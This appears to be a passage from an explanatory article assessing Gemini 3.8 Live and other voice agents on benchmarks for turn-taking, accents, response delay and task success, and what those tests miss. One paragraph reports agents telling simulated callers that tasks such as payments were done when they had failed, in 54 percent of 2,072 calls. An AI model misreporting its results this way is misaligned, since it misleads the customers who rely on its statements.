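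The new models handle turn-taking well when there is no background noise. Artificial Analysis tests whether a model waits through a pause, replies when the speaker has finished, deals with interruptions, and carries on when the listener murmurs "mm-hmm". 3.8 Live scores 96.1 percent and Extended Thinking 91.9 percent, compared with 72 to 74 percent for 3.1 Flash Live. The test includes murmurs only while the model is speaking, not while it is reasoning silently in the background.

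The evidence on accents is older. Ray and colleagues found that accents lowered the Gemini 2.5 model's score on retail tasks by one percentage point, while interruptions and similar behavior lowered it by 11. Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points. The tests used synthetic voices, and 3.8 Live may behave differently from a model released nine months earlier.

These recorded failures are more useful to a developer than the forum reports described earlier, which concern older Live models and the streaming version of Transcribe. They also show that customer feedback can miss an agent's failures. In 2,072 calls the simulated caller judged that its request had been met, but the agent had failed in 54 percent of them. The caller couldn't see the account, so it had to rely on statements from the agent such as "your payment is recorded".

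### How long callers wait

On Big Bench Audio, 3.8 Live takes 1.18 seconds on average to start speaking, slightly longer than 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting. Extended Thinking takes 1.35 seconds at its high setting, less than half the time 3.1 Flash Live takes at high.

The firm measures the time until the first sound, which for Extended Thinking may be a filler phrase, so the figure doesn't show how long callers wait for the answer.

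Delays in a real agent also depend on the software around the model. Grok Voice 3.0 starts speaking after 0.81 seconds on Artificial Analysis's questions, but the Grok agent in the billing test took 2.64 seconds. The results for 3.8 Live are closer together, at 1.18 and 1.66 seconds, so a developer could plan for a delay of one to two seconds, then measure the actual delay on a real phone line.

### What the tests leave out

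None of these results shows how well asynchronous function calling works. In Ray and colleagues' simulator, functions return results instantly, so the agent never has to keep a caller occupied during a ten-second lookup. Their simulated callers are also more patient than real ones and never forget anything. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a paper that proposes another test, criticizes τ-Voice and EVA-Bench because nothing happens in their simulated worlds between utterances. On a real call, a flight may sell out while the customer is deciding.

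The callers in τ-Voice and the banking test speak English, so the scores don't show how well the models handle the other 96 languages that Google lists. The tests also don't directly measure whether the models handle phone numbers and order IDs reliably, as Google DeepMind promises. Artificial Analysis has designed a test for this called τ-Entity, in which an agent phones a customer to collect one missing detail and has to get it exactly right in three audio conditions. The firm's main table doesn't include τ-Entity scores yet.

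The arena uses real people, but they are paid to follow a scenario and lose nothing if the booking is wrong. They don't try to trick the agent into an undeserved refund, and they aren't frightened or in a hurry.

Average scores also don't show how often an agent fails on a task it can do. In the billing test, each task was attempted three times, and the median system had both passes and failures on 45 of the 100 tasks, partly because the background noise changed. A developer learns little from one successful refund call and should repeat the test many times. Even at the arena's success rate of 93.2 percent, a shop that gets 120 simple requests an hour would have about eight failures an hour.

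The tests are too small to find rare errors reliably. If an agent sends money to the wrong account once in a thousand calls, a test of 97 calls will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. If the error does occur, it lowers the score by one task, the same as failing to update a customer's address.
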